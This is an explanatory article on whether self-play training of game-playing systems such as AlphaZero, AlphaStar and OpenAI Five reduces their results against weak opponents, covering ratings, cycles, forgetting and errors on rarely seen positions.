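# Whether self-play training makes a system weaker against weak opponents even as it improves against strong ones

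## Self-play, ratings and three ways to be weaker against weak opponents

In self-play training, a game-playing system learns by playing against current or earlier versions of itself. This method has produced superhuman programs in chess and Go, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, also count poker and video games among its successes. Because the system's opponents get stronger as it does, it plays hardly any games against weak opponents late in training. The question is whether it can then start to lose or draw more often against weak opponents while improving against strong ones.

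People who say that self-play training makes a system weaker against weak opponents may mean that its results against a given weak player got worse during training (a decline), that its results against weak players are poorer than its rating predicts (a shortfall), or that some generally weak player has a way of beating it (a blind spot). Evidence for one often has little bearing on the others. Distinguishing them requires some background on how the training works, what a rating measures and what perfect play guarantees.

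### One round of training

The standard example is AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a training loop built around a single neural network. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each move, written **p**, and a number, v, that estimates how the game will end, from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win). Its weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

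The program chooses each move in a training game by running a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play per simulation. At each position, the search favours moves with a high probability from the network, a high average value so far and few visits. After 800 simulations, the share of visits to each available move gives a new set of probabilities, **π**. These are usually better than the network's original probabilities because the search has corrected some of them. The program picks a move at random according to **π**, then uses the same network and search to choose the other side's reply, and continues until the game ends with a result z.

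Every position from the game now serves as a training example. The network's weights θ move in the direction that reduces

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The updated network plays the next games. In chess, training took nine hours on DeepMind's hardware and covered 44 million games and 700,000 updates.

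*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes self-play methods as teaching themselves which examples to learn from. This is convenient, but it also means that the network's examples come from positions that two copies of the same program reach. The search also uses the program's own network to help choose the imagined opponent's replies. AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the root of each search, so its training games contain some odd moves, but no term in the loss represents an opponent who habitually plays badly.

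Self-play has a good reason to train a system against opponents of its own strength. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that a much weaker opponent gives almost no learning signal, because the system already wins nearly every game and small changes to its weights leave the result the same. Equally strong opponents keep providing a signal. But training this way assumes that a version which beats its predecessor also beats everything the predecessor could beat, and this can fail when strategies beat one another in a cycle.

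### Scores, ratings and payoff matrices

A player's score is its average points per game, with a win worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. In 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading conventional chess engine, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, for a score of (28 + 0.5 × 72)/100 = 0.64.

An Elo rating condenses many such scores into one number per player. The ratings are set so that the difference between two of them predicts the expected score:

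expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. The formula gives 0.50 for d = 0, 0.76 for d = 200 and 0.91 for d = 400. *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the International Chess Federation (FIDE), describes the formula as a close approximation to the tables FIDE uses in practice. The current tables, from FIDE (2023), give 0.92 for a 400-point lead. After each game the player's rating changes by K × (score − expected score), where K is a constant between 10 and 40 that depends mostly on the player's experience and level. AlphaZero's score of 0.64 against Stockfish corresponds to a lead of about 100 points.

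Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and they depend on who played whom. Silver and colleagues computed AlphaZero's rising rating curve in chess from games among its own checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) and Stockfish. The only weak players in those games were AlphaZero's early checkpoints.

A payoff matrix lists each player's score against every other player, which a single rating does not show. In the following example, A, B and C have ratings of 2400, 2200 and 2000, and each row gives one player's scores.

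| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.24 | – | 0.76 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.24 | – |

These results are transitive because A beats B, B beats C, and A also beats C. The next example changes only the results between A and C.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.24 | – | 0.76 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.24 | – |

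In the second matrix, A still beats B and B still beats C, but A loses to C, so the results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ratings fitted to this matrix come out nearly equal and predict about 0.50 for every pairing, which is wrong for all of them. Such trios exist among real players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that beats KataGo, a Go program stronger than human professionals, but that most amateurs can beat.

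Transitivity in this sense concerns only who beats whom. Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a narrower class of games, in which one rating per player accounts for the size of every result, as Elo's model requires. If A scored 0.75 against C, the order of the three players would stay the same, but A would be doing worse against C, the weakest player, than the ratings predict.

### What perfect play guarantees

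Ratings compare players with one another, while game theory supplies a fixed standard. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) sets out this standard for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The minimax value of a position is the result when both sides play perfectly from there. An equilibrium strategy secures at least the minimax value of the game, on average, against any opponent. The best response to a player is the strategy that scores highest against that player, and the player's exploitability is how far its score against the best response falls below the minimax value.

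Rock-paper-scissors shows how these are related. With ties worth half a point, the value of the game is 0.5. Someone who always plays rock scores 0 against the best response, paper, and so has an exploitability of 0.5. Someone who picks each option at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero. But that player also averages only 0.5 against someone who always plays rock, when playing paper would score 1. An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game's value on average, but it doesn't necessarily exploit a bad opponent's mistakes.

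Exploitability is a poor measure of general strength for a related reason. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player with one losing line that a clever opponent can find is maximally exploitable, just like a player who always resigns. Very strong programs can also be far from perfect without anyone noticing in ordinary play. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) distinguish a "champion", which plays well from the starting position, from an "expert", which finds an optimal move in every position that legal play can reach. AlphaZero-style training aims to produce a champion, and a weak opponent may well steer the game into positions that only an expert would be sure to play well.

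### Decline, shortfall and blind spot

A decline is a drop in a system's score against the same weak opponent as training continues. Suppose an early checkpoint plays 1,000 games against a weak engine W, winning 900 and drawing 100, for a score of 0.95. A later checkpoint scores 0.64 against the early one, so it is about 100 Elo points stronger, but against W it wins 800 and draws 200, for a score of 0.90. Under the Elo formula, its score against W should have risen to 0.97. Establishing a decline requires testing several checkpoints against the same opponent over many games. With only 100 games per checkpoint, the drop from 0.95 to 0.90 would be two standard errors, and chance alone produces a difference that large about one time in twenty.

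The search settings also have to stay the same, because changing the amount of look-ahead can change results against weak players without any training. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports an example from Leela Chess Zero, an AlphaZero-like engine, in games where it starts without one of its pieces to give a weaker opponent a head start. With its usual search, more look-ahead improves its play only up to a point. After that, it plays more like an engine facing an equal from the normal starting position, and it does worse.

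A shortfall is a score against weak opponents, at one point in training, that is lower than the system's rating against strong ones predicts. For example, a checkpoint rated 2800 from games against its near equals should score 0.76 against a 2600 player, 0.91 against a 2400 player and 0.99 against a 2000 player. If it scores 0.76, 0.88 and 0.93 instead, the gap widens as the opponents get weaker. Testing one checkpoint is enough to show this, provided that it plays opponents of several strengths and its rating comes only from games against the strong ones. If games against weak players also counted towards the rating, poor results in them would lower it and hide part of the gap.

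A shortfall can occur without a decline. For example, the score against W might rise from 0.90 to 0.92 during training when the rating predicts a rise to 0.97. Shortfalls also occur outside self-play. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports 836 games between human players exactly 400 points apart, in which the favourites scored 88.2% against an official expectation of 92%. Some of the shortfall in a self-play program may therefore come from the rating model, so it is more informative to compare the program with players of similar strength who learned in some other way.

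A blind spot is a kind of position that the system misplays so badly that a generally weak player who reaches it can win. Player C in the second matrix above has found one. C scores 0.24 against B, and B scores 0.24 against A, so C should be rated about 400 points below A and score about 0.09 against it, but C scores 0.70. One such player is enough to show a blind spot, as long as it wins far more often than the rating gap implies (the formula predicts about one win in 100 games at a gap of 800 points). The blind spot need not be new, since every earlier checkpoint may have had it too, and it need not affect results against ordinary weak players, who may never reach the position.

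It is much harder to show that a system has no weakness than to show that it has one. Computing an exact best response in Go or full-scale poker is infeasible, so Timbers and colleagues train a second program to approximate one. If that program finds no weakness, a better search still might. They suggest that the amount of training the second program needs to find a weakness also measures how well hidden it is.

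### Why a draw can count as a weakness

In the example of a decline, the later checkpoint drew more games but lost none. Whether that makes it weaker depends on the standard used. Silver and colleagues note a common belief that perfect chess ends in a draw. If it does, a program that draws every game from the starting position achieves the minimax value.

A draw against a much weaker opponent lowers the stronger player's rating. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, gives an example from the chess statistician Jeff Sonas in which a 2650 grandmaster plays a 1900 player. Under the current rules, the grandmaster's expected score rounds to 1.00, so the grandmaster gains nothing from a win and loses five points for a draw. Sonas also counted 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents below 2000. The stronger side scored 192 points, or 96.5%, below the 98% or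 more expected from the FIDE table. *truth from zero* (2017) calculates, from the ratings of a computer chess championship, that drawing two or three games in every 20 caps the stronger player's rating at about 3500–3600.

The rating view is the right one for this question because weak opponents make mistakes. The starting position may be a draw, but after the opponent blunders it is often a win, and a program that then draws has lost half a point even by the standard of perfect play. Other draws are harder to classify. The weak player may have made no decisive error, perhaps because the program chose simple positions in which errors were unlikely. The program need not have made any mistake against perfect play in such a game, yet a stronger practical player would have set more problems and won more often. The two kinds of draw look the same in a bare score, so one has to check the games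 to see whether the program ever had a winning position. Go is simpler in this respect because Silver and colleagues treat it as a game of wins and losses only, so every dropped point is a lost game.

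## How training against the latest version can lose skills against earlier ones

Each self-play update adjusts the network to do better in the kind of games it has just played. When all of those games are against the latest version, the update reinforces whatever beats that version. A skill the system never needs against this opponent doesn't affect the results, so the training does nothing to preserve it. The skill may survive because it shares weights with skills still in use, or it may fade as the weights change.

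Suppose early versions of a system for a war game attack in the first minute with a few cheap soldiers. Later versions learn to stop the attack by building a wall, and the attack disappears from the training games. The wall is now a waste of money, so a version that skips it beats a version that builds it. After more training, the system has stopped building walls, and an early version can beat it with the old attack. Researchers call this kind of loss "forgetting", and it happened here even though every update improved the system's results against its opponent at the time.

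The early attackers may be poor players in every other respect, in which case forgetting has made the system worse against weak opponents. But they may also be nearly as strong as the current system and play in a different style. Experiments on forgetting often don't establish how strong the opponents were, which leaves it unclear whether the system got worse against weak ones.

### The disc game

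Balduzzi and colleagues use an artificial example, the disc game, to show how completely self-play can fail when beating the previous version doesn't mean beating all the earlier ones.

Each player in the disc game is a point in a disc. The result between **v** = (v₁, v₂) and **w** = (w₁, w₂) is

φ(**v**, **w**) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

and **v** wins if this is positive. For two points on the rim of a disc of radius 1, the result is the sine of the angle from **v** anticlockwise to **w**. So **v** beats every player less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to every player less than half a turn clockwise. Moving outwards from the centre makes a player's wins and losses larger in the same proportion. Every player except the one at the exact centre, which ties with everyone, beats half of the disc and loses to the other half.

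Self-play in this game moves clockwise. Each new version beats the last one, but after a full turn the system is back where it started, with no overall improvement.

Few games are purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, the result is the difference between the two players' ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins and losses cancel out over the whole population. They add that cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or have hidden information, as in poker and the video game StarCraft. Chess and Go have neither feature, which is one reason to expect less forgetting in those games.

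### A cycle on top of steady progress

Successful self-play systems do get stronger, so a more realistic example needs both parts. Let the result between two checkpoints k steps apart, from the newer one's side, be

0.1k + sin(40k°)

The first term is a steady gain in strength. The second is a disc game in which each new checkpoint moves 40 degrees clockwise around the rim. The log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the newer checkpoint's chance of winning, is one scale Balduzzi and colleagues use for results. A gain of 0.1 on that scale equals about 17 Elo points.

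The newest checkpoint has an advantage of 0.1 + 0.64 = 0.74 over its predecessor, which gives it a score of 0.68. Against the checkpoint six steps back, its advantage is 0.6 − 0.87 = −0.27, a score of 0.43, so it loses even though that opponent is about 100 Elo points weaker in the steady part.

The next table shows how later checkpoints scored against one early checkpoint, W, at the high and low points of the cycle.

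| Steps after W | Score from the steady part alone | Score with the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The score against W falls between steps 2 and 7, between 11 and 16, and between 20 and 25. Each fall is a decline, and each low point is also a shortfall because the score is below what the steady part predicts, but none of them lasts. Testing only at steps 7 and 11 would show a large improvement, while testing only at steps 11 and 16 would show a large decline.

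The system loses to W only around step 7. The cyclic term stays between -1 and 1 while the steady lead keeps growing, so the newer checkpoint is always ahead from step 8 onwards. In general, a cycle can make a system lose to a weaker opponent only if the cyclic term is larger than the gap in strength. A moderate cycle therefore makes a system lose to slightly weaker opponents with the right style and score less well against much weaker ones.

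### Evidence from wrestling and Dota 2

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, tested the effect of training against older versions. They trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to wrestle in a ring, where a wrestler wins by knocking the other down or pushing it out. For each body type, they trained four agents that differed in how far back their training opponents came from. They then matched the four against one another after equal amounts of training. The win rates are averages over 30 points in training, with 800 bouts at each.

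| Training opponents | Humanoid: won | Humanoid: lost | Ant: won | Ant: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Last fifth of the history | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Last half of the history | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

The remaining bouts were draws. For both bodies, the agent that trained only against its latest version won least often. But the humanoid that trained against its whole history lost just as often as the one that trained only against the latest version. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained humanoid can't stand and loses within a few steps, whereas an untrained ant in a small ring is still a good opponent. If they are right, old opponents are useful in training only while they still challenge the system somewhat.

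These bouts were between agents at the same stage of training, so they show a weakness against different styles but don't measure results against weak wrestlers. Each row also comes from a single agent per body, and Bansal and colleagues note that training runs with different random seeds often produce different behaviour. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) later found a much smaller difference between agents trained against the latest version and agents trained against random past versions. When the two played each other, win rates were within about four percentage points of even in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, and within one point in RoboSumo, another wrestling simulation.

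Bansal and colleagues also noticed that agents trained for a very long time played well against their own opponent but poorly against agents from runs with other seeds. Win rates oscillated during training as each side adapted to the other, as one would expect from a cycle. When three agents trained together, each against current and past versions of all three, the humanoid clearly improved and the ant performed about the same. Here too, the unfamiliar opponents were of similar strength.

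OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, and it beat the reigning world champions in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions, to avoid what the paper calls "strategy collapse". In strategy collapse, an agent forgets how to handle a wide variety of opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its immediate predecessor.

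The past opponents were not a uniform sample. Each stored version i had a quality score qᵢ, and the system drew it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. When the current agent beat version i, the score fell by

0.01 / (N pᵢ)

where N is the number of stored versions. When version i won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by pᵢ makes up for the fact that some versions play less often, so on average a version's score falls in proportion to how often the current agent beats it. Versions that always lose soon drop out of the sample. While OpenAI Five was improving quickly, this removed nearly all of its older versions, and as progress slowed, many more past versions stayed in use.

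This rule does little to protect the system's results against weak opponents. It removes an old version once the system beats it reliably, and no later result raises that version's score. If the system then forgot how to beat that version, it would return only gradually, as the other versions' scores fell. Berner and colleagues present no comparison run without the 20% of games against old versions, so their choice shows that they expected forgetting but not how much occurred.

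Berner and colleagues tested the finished system against the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. The wins include many games in which opponents gave up early, but the win rate is still about 99% without them. Any shortfall against ordinary human players was therefore probably small, though testing only the finished version can't show whether an earlier one did better.

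### Fictitious self-play and its cost

A more systematic remedy for forgetting is fictitious self-play. The system stores a frozen copy of each version as training proceeds. For each training game, it picks an opponent from all the stored copies with equal probability, and it learns to maximize its average result against them. An update that improves its play against the latest version but makes it lose to many older ones lowers that average.

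In rock-paper-scissors, for example, plain self-play goes from rock to paper to scissors and back forever. In fictitious self-play, the store starts with rock, and the best reply is paper. Against one rock and one paper, the best reply is still paper, which scores 0.75 on average. With one rock and two papers, scissors does as well as paper, and with one rock and three papers, scissors is better. The player keeps switching, but less and less often, and the share of each option in the store approaches one third.

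In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of stored versions converges to an equilibrium in this way, but the latest version may not. In rock-paper-scissors, the latest version always plays a single option, which another option beats. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply if only the final checkpoint is deployed. Training against a mixture can still work better than training against the latest version alone. In two highly cyclic games about dividing limited resources, Balduzzi and colleagues found that an even mixture of earlier agents worked far better than plain self-play.

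If the system plays equally often against each of 100 stored versions, half of its games are against the oldest 50, and only one in 100 is against the latest. It already beats most of the old versions nearly every time, so it learns very little from those games.

Prioritised fictitious self-play spends fewer games on past versions that the system already beats easily, because it chooses opponents according to how often they beat the current system. If three past versions win 1%, 10% and 40% of their games against it, they get about 2%, 20% and 78% of the training games. If the system forgets how to beat a version, that version starts winning again and gets a larger share. In a game with many draws, however, choosing opponents only by their wins would leave out a weak opponent that often draws but never wins.

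### AlphaStar's comparison of training methods

The most direct measurement of forgetting comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of choosing an agent's training opponents, using one map, one of the game's three races and the same limit on training. They rated each method in 11,000 games against a separate set of test agents. They also measured forgetting by averaging, over the course of training, the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions.

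| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version (plain self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious) | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions by how often they win (prioritised) | 1273 | 70% |
| Half plain, half prioritised | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent, but on average over training it lost more often than not to at least one past version of itself. Fictitious self-play avoided this but finished 376 Elo points lower, which corresponds to an expected score of 0.10 against the plain self-play agent. The prioritised method recovered some of those points. Mixing it half and half with plain self-play kept the higher win rate against past versions with no loss in rating. Fictitious self-play might have caught up with more training, since all four methods had the same training limit.

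A version scores 50% against an exact copy of itself, so if a later version wins only 46% against that copy, the system has become worse against that opponent. But the lowest of many estimated win rates tends to be too low by chance, and Vinyals and colleagues don't identify the past versions behind the 46%, which may have been recent and nearly as strong as the current agent. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole 25-point difference from the mixed method, which had almost the same rating. The comparison is therefore good evidence that plain self-play loses skills against earlier versions, but weaker evidence that it loses skills against generally weak players.

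For the full system, DeepMind (2019) found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong enough agents, so it built a league with three kinds of agent. The main agents trained against themselves and against all past players, with some past players prioritized over others. "Main exploiters" trained only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. "League exploiters" looked for weaknesses across the league. An exploiter could use a narrow strategy that other agents would easily beat, so a main agent that lost to it might have a blind spot. In the smaller comparison, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824.

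The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues computed the equilibrium mixture of all the players that existed at each point in the run. The mixture gave most of its weight to recent players, which suggests that they beat the old ones without much forgetting. The main agents also improved over time against agents outside the league that had learned particular human strategies, while the main exploiters got worse. Each agent also played the "elite" computer player built into the game, a fixed and much weaker opponent, but Vinyals and colleagues combined those results with the league games into one rating, which doesn't show whether the score against the built-in player ever fell.

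### Whether cycles shrink as players improve

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that in games people play for enjoyment, cycles mostly affect mediocre players. It compares such a game to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of styles that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to everyone, wide in the middle and narrow again near perfect play. If so, forgetting should become less of a problem as a self-play system gets stronger.

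Czarnecki and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the wide middle. They assign every strategy an identity number, which players signal through their opening moves. Each player then looks up who is supposed to win and plays accordingly. As long as either side can still win after the signalling, this can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a single large cycle. In Go, players can exchange about 1,000 bits by placing stones on their own halves of the board, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would use these strategies, and they would be poor at Go, but the construction proves that vast cycles exist somewhere below the top.

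The claim that the top is narrow is based on experiments with several small board games. For each game, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players from conventional search programs, varying the amount of look-ahead and the random seed, and made some of the players try to lose. From the payoff matrix, they computed an equilibrium mixture and called the players in it the top cluster. They removed those players, computed a new equilibrium for the rest, and repeated this until no players were left. A large cluster means that many players at a similar level beat one another in cycles. The clusters were largest at middling strength and smaller among the strongest and weakest players.

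Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated learning with a limited memory. The learner starts with the k weakest players and repeatedly replaces the oldest with the weakest available player that beats the group on average. With a small k, the learner went in cycles. Above a critical k, it reached the best player in almost all of the real games. No memory was large enough in the disc game, while a memory of one was enough in a game that follows Elo's formula. They infer that a system that starts out strong, because it searches ahead or has first learned from human games, needs a less elaborate method for choosing training opponents. This would fit AlphaZero's success with plain self-play and AlphaStar's need for a league.

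The board games in these tests were tiny and did not include chess. Go, for example, was played on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The ninth data set came from AlphaStar's league, and Czarnecki and colleagues warn that its shape partly reflects how the league worked. Later agents trained specifically to beat the early agents, which never trained against later ones, and this makes the bottom of the league look unusually free of cycles.

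Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play. They collected over a billion games from two online chess servers and built payoff matrices from samples of these games and the players' ratings. They then measured the size of the clusters and counted trios in rock-paper-scissors cycles. Both measures were highest at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where most of the players are, and fell at higher and lower ratings. Sanjaya and colleagues think that the cycles hold players back at these levels. But a level with more players probably also has more styles, and game records alone can't show which explains the pattern. Still, the result supports the spinning top in a full-sized game played by humans.

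Neither study establishes what happens when a strong player meets a much weaker one, because a narrow top means only that there are few cycles among the strongest players. Czarnecki and colleagues present a simplified model in which every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one, but that model rules out a weaker player beating a stronger one by assumption. For the clusters they measure in real games, they prove only that a higher cluster does at least as well as a lower one when each chooses its best mixture of players. A single member of the higher cluster can still lose to a single member of the lower one, so the theory is consistent with a case like KataGo's, in which a top Go program loses to an opponent that most amateurs can beat.

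## Positions that only weak opponents reach

A self-play system can do badly against weak opponents even in a game without cycles. As the system improves, it stops making certain bad moves for either side, and the positions that follow them disappear from its training games. A weak opponent still makes those moves, so the system has to play positions it has rarely seen or last saw when it was much weaker.

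Positions that take several mistakes to reach disappear from self-play especially fast. Suppose a position needs three particular bad moves. An early version that makes each of them one time in ten reaches the position in one game out of 1,000. A later version that makes each of them one time in 1,000 reaches it in one game out of a billion, and AlphaZero's entire chess training covered only 44 million games.

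The lack of training on these positions need not do harm, because a network can often evaluate a new position from similar ones. A chess network that has learned what a queen is worth will probably rate an opponent who gives one away as losing, even if that exact position never came up in training. The gap matters only where the network generalises badly and the search doesn't correct the error.

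### How accuracy depends on experience

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero agents until they played tic-tac-toe perfectly. Because the game is solved, they could then compare the network's forecast for every legal position with the true result. Many forecasts were badly wrong, and some confidently predicted a loss in a winning position. The errors were largest in positions that the agents had rarely or never visited in training.

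In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that AlphaZero networks playing Connect Four were more accurate on frequent positions than on rare ones, even though the frequent positions were harder to judge. The most frequent positions come early in the game, and a conventional solver needs far longer to work them out than the rarer positions that come later.

Grupen and colleagues also simulated a terrible opponent by having a trained agent play 100,000 games against itself and forcing it to choose the move that its search rated lowest. The network's forecast favoured the wrong side in 10,241 endgame positions in tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board and 52,768 in Connect Four. They didn't report how many endgame positions the games reached, so the error rate is unknown. A wrong forecast also doesn't always lead to a wrong move. Grupen and colleagues suspect that such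 errors help explain how a weak program can beat a superhuman Go program, but they didn't test this. They found low accuracy on rare positions, but because they checked only fully trained agents, their results don't show whether accuracy had fallen during training.

### Ways to keep bad moves in training

AlphaZero's exploration noise brings some unusual moves into the training games. The version in *Impartial Games* replaces each move probability p at the root of the search with 0.75p + 0.25η, where η is random, so the search tries moves that the network would have ignored. But if a move turns out to be bad, the search soon shifts to others, and the program seldom plays it. The noise therefore does more to help the program find good moves that the network underrates than to give it practice against obvious blunders.

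Programs can also choose moves at random, with each move's probability proportional to how often the search visited it, but they often do so only early in the game. Grupen and colleagues reduced this randomness in their agents after 5 moves in tic-tac-toe and after 21 in Connect Four. With less randomness, blunders later in the game become rare in training.

Random starting positions address the problem more directly. When Grupen and colleagues started each tic-tac-toe training game from a random legal position, the network made almost no large errors. They note that this doesn't scale to more complex games, which have far too many legal positions. A designer can instead choose unusual starting positions. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes a chess puzzle in which AlphaZero chose the wrong move and its network rated every legal move as winning. A version trained by self-play from puzzle positions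 chose the right move and judged the position correctly, although this is only one example.

Another option is to change how often the network trains on each position. Neumann and Gros cite an experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, who trained a chess network on annotated human games. The network solved more puzzles when every position was equally likely to be selected than when common positions were selected more often. Grupen and colleagues added rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions on which the network's outputs were inconsistent, and sometimes used the value forecasts to choose the training moves. Together, these changes cut the average squared error, which can be at most 4, on positions from the worst-move games from 2.63 to 1.20 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four.

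Training on stored older games keeps positions with old mistakes in the data for longer, but the stored results also come from weaker play. If an early version blundered and its equally weak opponent failed to take advantage, the network learns from the stored result that the blunder was harmless. Replaying such positions with the current version would give more reliable results but would require extra games.

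Search during the actual game can correct the network's errors without any change to the training. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's performance in tic-tac-toe dropped considerably when it had to play without search. But the search uses the same network to decide which moves to examine, so a bad enough error in the network can make the search fail too.

### Weakly and strongly solved games

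A game is weakly solved when a known strategy secures its minimax value from the starting position against any opponent. It is strongly solved when a known strategy secures the minimax value from every legal position. *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games* (Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling, 2021) points out that a weak solution may fail to punish mistakes. Checkers, for example, is weakly solved as a draw, so if the opponent blunders into a lost position, the strategy still only has to draw.

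How much a weak solution can miss depends on the value of the game. If the first player can force a win, a weak solution for that player has to win against every reply, including bad ones. For the second player, the value is a loss, and any strategy achieves at least that, so a weak solution gives the second player no guidance on what to do if the first player makes a mistake.

A self-play system similarly has little incentive to learn positions that good play rarely reaches, because it trains mainly on the games that good play produces. *Impartial Games* uses "champion" for a system that plays well from the starting position but not necessarily elsewhere. Even a champion may draw with a weak player after being given a winning position.

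### Small Chinese checkers

Ahmad and colleagues tested how close an AlphaZero agent comes to solving a small version of Chinese checkers. Two players, with three pieces each on a 4×4 board, race to move their pieces into the opposite corner. A solver had already computed the true result of all 309,452 legal positions. There are no draws under perfect play, and the first player can force a win.

The agent trained for 50 rounds of 800 games, with 256 simulations per move. Ahmad and colleagues measured its progress in three ways:

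- For the ultra-weak measure, they checked how often the agent's games against itself ended in the correct result, a win for the first player.
- For the weak measure, they had the agent play first, tried every possible reply at each of the opponent's turns, and counted the share of the resulting games that the agent won.
- For the strong measure, they checked how often the agent predicted the right result and chose an optimal move across all positions.

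The first player was winning every self-play game by round 12. By round 18, the agent correctly predicted the result of every position that occurred in its own games. The next table shows the agent's results against all possible replies when it used 1,024 simulations per move.

| Training rounds | Share of games won | Different positions reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 147,813 |
| 10 | 95.5% | 45,390 |
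| 20 | 98.0% | 22,633 |
| 30 | 97.5% | 35,272 |
| 40 | 97.6% | 25,236 |

Search alone was enough to win most of these games, since the network was untrained. Training added about nine percentage points and left the opponent with far fewer positions to aim for. The drop of half a point after round 20 is too small to count as a decline, and Ahmad and colleagues describe the results as levelling off.

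The remaining 2% or so is a share of all possible games, not a loss rate against any real player. It also doesn't show that weak replies in particular caused trouble, because as long as the agent plays correctly, every reply available to its opponent loses, and none is a mistake by the standard of perfect play.

On the strong measure, which covers all positions, accuracy rose with training. It remained lower than in the positions that the agent's own strategy allowed the opponent to reach, where accuracy was almost perfect. So the agent was less accurate in positions outside its usual play, but its accuracy there had not fallen.

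The training games also became unexpectedly short, averaging only about five turns after round 20. Ahmad and colleagues think the agent had learned that the second player always loses, so it no longer had a reason to prefer one of that player's moves to another. It often chose moves that lost quickly. If they are right, the agent was getting less practice against stubborn defence as well as against blunders.

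### Nim and the problem of parity

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the right move by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, at least one move makes every count even and wins.

*Impartial Games* trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. It rated each new checkpoint by playing it against all earlier ones, and also measured how often the value network correctly classified positions as winning or losing. Accuracy was measured on all positions for five heaps, and on random samples of 10,000 for six and seven heaps.

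| Heaps | Elo rating during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rose quickly | About 90% |
| 6 | Rose more slowly | Over 60% |
| 7 | Rose, then stalled after about 420 rounds | About 50%, no better than guessing |

An agent's rating could therefore rise even though it had learned almost nothing about most positions. Accuracy improved steadily with five heaps and hovered around 50% with seven, so it didn't fall in either case. The seven-heap agent wasn't a strong player even from the starting position, where it failed to identify any of the three winning moves after four million simulations.

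One of the five-heap positions shows how an agent can fail to punish a mistake. The game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the winning first move is to take the whole heap of nine. The trained network gave this move a probability of 97.9%. If a weak opponent goes first and takes two counters from the heap of seven, the heaps become 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, and the only winning reply is to take seven counters from the heap of nine. The network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. After about four million simulations, the search had tried the winning reply only about nine times.

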